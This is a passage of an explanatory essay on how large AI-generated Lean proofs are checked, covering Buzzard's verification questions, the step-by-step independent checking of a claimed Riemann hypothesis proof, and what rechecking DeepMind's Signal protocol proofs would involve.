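Buzzard begins by asking whether the formal statement means the same as the informal one. Under Fermat's Last Theorem, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is at least 3. Buzzard shows a Lean version that looks right but uses natural numbers, which include zero in Lean. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, although it would reject any attempted proof.

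A Lean expert would spot that mistake in seconds, but mistakes in the underlying definitions are harder to find. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the building blocks of finite symmetry. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the difficult ones carefully. He considers the fact that Axiom's system proved the statement by far the strongest evidence that it is right.

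This reasoning works for the classification because many mistakes, such as leaving a group off the list, would make the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove. It works much less well for Signal, where a mistaken definition, such as one that leaves the attacker unable to decrypt anything, can make a theorem easier to prove. DeepMind's test with two old bugs is better evidence.

The Lean code may also prove a different theorem from the paper's. Buzzard counts about 38 OpenAI results whose Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the main theorem, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed it did.

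The next step is to check that the code compiles, which can take a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard's computer ran out of memory. The code compiled on a machine that Anthropic then lent Buzzard, with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Buzzard had put the files in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because AI-written code could in theory delete things while it compiles. DeepMind's proofs are half as long, so an outsider may need to borrow a large machine for them too.

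Buzzard also asks whether the compiled code proves the stated theorem. A changed definition somewhere in a large project could make a theorem with a familiar name trivial. The comparator tool guards against this.

The proof could still exploit a bug in Lean's kernel. Comparator has a "paranoid" mode for this, and checking the proof with independent kernels also helps.

### The Riemann hypothesis check

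On 20 November, eight days after Buzzard's post, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's model Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes how the checks that followed corresponded to Buzzard's questions.

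The meaning of the statement was unusually easy to settle. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, already had a definition of the hypothesis, which concerns the points *s* where the Riemann zeta function ζ is zero:

If ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* ≠ 1 and *s* is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of *s* is ½.

Alpöge's files had to prove that statement, with Mathlib's own definition of ζ. Andrew Sutherland of MIT spent the day running checks and posting the results. The times in this table, in UTC, come from Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*:

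| Finished on 20 November | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16:43 | Compile all 175,187 modules | No errors |
| About 18:17 | Replay every module through Lean's kernel | All accepted |
| 19:05 | Run the exported proof through nanoda | Accepted after 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| 21:19 | Run it through another independent kernel, con-leche | Accepted after about 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| 21:19 | Compare the statements with con-leche | All five main theorems match |
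| About 21:55 | Run every module through lean4lean | All accepted |

Sutherland also confirmed that the theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms and that the Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones. The second check matters because altering Mathlib's definition of ζ could make the hypothesis easy to prove.

The con-leche version that came with a recent Lean release stopped without a result because it did not support one kind of definition in the proof. Sutherland recorded this as "declined", since the program had found no error, and a newer version accepted the proof. Anyone who rechecks a large Lean project has to distinguish "declined" from "rejected", or a limitation of the checker could look like a flaw in the proof.

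At 22:05, comparator was still running. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities announced that comparator and con-leche had both confirmed the match with Mathlib's statement, and that Lean's kernel and several independent checkers had accepted the proof.

Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, so an Anthropic tool helped to check an Anthropic proof. But other people can repeat the main checks without Claude, because the page has logs, file fingerprints and the exported proof (a 7.7-gigabyte download) as well as a verdict.

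### How a check of the Signal proofs would differ

DeepMind's proofs came out ten days before Alpöge's Riemann proof and are less than half as long. At the speed nanoda checked the Riemann proof, their 6.5 million lines would take about 11 minutes on the same machine. This is a rough estimate, because some lines need far more work than others. Five modules of the Riemann proof exceeded lean4lean's default step limit because they required long kernel calculations, and they passed only after Sutherland raised the limit. Proofs about machine code may contain many such calculations, especially if the agents could not use `native_decide`.

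Even if the Signal proofs took a hundred times longer per line, nanoda would finish checking them in less than a day, so computing time probably does not explain why no outside recheck has appeared. The Riemann hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics, and many people who knew Lean wanted to know at once whether the proof was right.

A much bigger difference is in the statement being proved. Mathlib has a standard definition of the Riemann hypothesis, but there is no equally accepted definition of security for libsignal. An outsider who ran comparator would be checking DeepMind's proofs against DeepMind's own specifications. A match would confirm that the agents had proved what the company's experts approved, but not that the experts had approved the right specifications.

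Chaudhuri and colleagues explain that an agent wrote the specifications under human guidance, although AI Founders credits people with the 26,000 trusted lines in its headline. An independent reading is more valuable because the people who approved the specifications had also guided the agent that wrote them.

A reviewer would also have to compare the Lean statements with the paper's English, because most people will read only the English. Torres mentions a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. They show that the Lean proof published with the result does not match the written proof. A successful Lean check may therefore be no evidence that the written argument is correct.

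DeepMind's abstract uses the word "authentication", but AI Founders points out that the proofs do not cover authentication against an attacker who already has a quantum computer. The proofs also leave out deniability, the property that Bob cannot use a record of the conversation to prove to others that Alice wrote a message. Someone who read only the abstract might not notice either limit.

### Reuse

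Public reports up to 5 December 2026 describe no reuse of the specifications, the processor model or the proofs, whether in Signal's work on libsignal, Signal Shot, Lean libraries such as CSLib, or work on other protocols and programs.

Signal's developers already run the SPQR proofs whenever they change the code. AI Founders quotes Signal's Ehren Kret as calling the conversion of live code into valid Lean theorems a "fundamental breakthrough" (translated from the Czech), but this praise does not commit Signal to repeating the conversion for each release.

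CSLib, a Lean library meant as a foundation for computer science teaching, research and verification, has close ties to DeepMind. June 2026 slides from Lean list Swarat Chaudhuri and Pushmeet Kohli, who both co-wrote the AlphaProof Code paper, on its steering committee. These ties could make it easier for CSLib to adopt parts of the release, but the slides predate it by five months and are not evidence of a plan to do so.

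Chaudhuri and colleagues treat the processor model as a separate component of AlphaProof Code, and the older *LNSym* project shows how this can work. It uses one model of Armv8 for several programs, so a new program needs its own specification and proofs but not a new description of the processor. Users can also build the specifications, proofs and tests separately.

### New versions of libsignal

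Because DeepMind's theorems concern a program compiled with libsignal 0.105.4, each later version needs its own proofs.

AI Founders calls the proofs disposable and the specification the real product. This is mostly right for upkeep. The effect of an ARM instruction does not change when Signal edits a function, and the definition of forward secrecy can stay the same as long as the protocol is meant to provide the same guarantee. Most of the trusted lines could therefore stay the same after a routine update, and people would have to review only the ones that changed. But disposable proofs are practical only if producing new ones takes few resources, and outsiders cannot judge that without knowing what resources the first set required.

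Publicly available models can do some of this work. The Lean slides describe how Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore used Claude to help verify part of Move, a language for blockchain programs. Claude repaired proofs and handled routine cases, but new proof strategies still needed human insight. The project took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI, and produced 39,000 lines. DeepMind's proofs are more than 160 times as long, and nobody outside the company knows their structure as well as Sergey knew that of his project.

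Alpöge's proof used Lean 4.33.1, and the copy of lean4lean supplied with Lean 4.36.0 could not read the older version's core files, so Sutherland used a copy built with Lean 4.33.1. Anyone rechecking the Signal proofs in a few years may likewise need tools built with an old version of Lean.

Updated proofs would still cover only part of the library. AI Founders lists five libsignal modules outside the verified components: zkgroup, attest, account-keys, usernames and media. If Signal introduced a bug affecting only one of these modules, the current theorems could all remain true.

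### Parallel projects

Several other groups verify Rust code in Lean. They began before DeepMind's release and did not build on it.

Microsoft verifies the Rust code of its SymCrypt library while developers are still writing it. Verifying source code makes the proofs easier to maintain, because when a programmer changes one Rust function, the proofs about unrelated functions can usually stay the same. However, Microsoft has to trust Aeneas and the compiler, and its theorems do not cover an attacker who steals keys.

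Beneficial AI Foundation's *Curve25519-dalek* describes similar work on the elliptic-curve library that Signal uses. Thousands of other projects use the library too, so a proof about one of its functions is useful well beyond Signal. The foundation has chosen a subset of the functions to verify, and it also wants to learn how to make large-scale verification faster and cheaper.

Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* reports on the company's use of Aeneas and hax, another translator, on libraries for zero-knowledge virtual machines, which produce short proofs that a program ran correctly. The company planned to join Signal Shot, so it may bring experience from those libraries to Signal independently of DeepMind's files.
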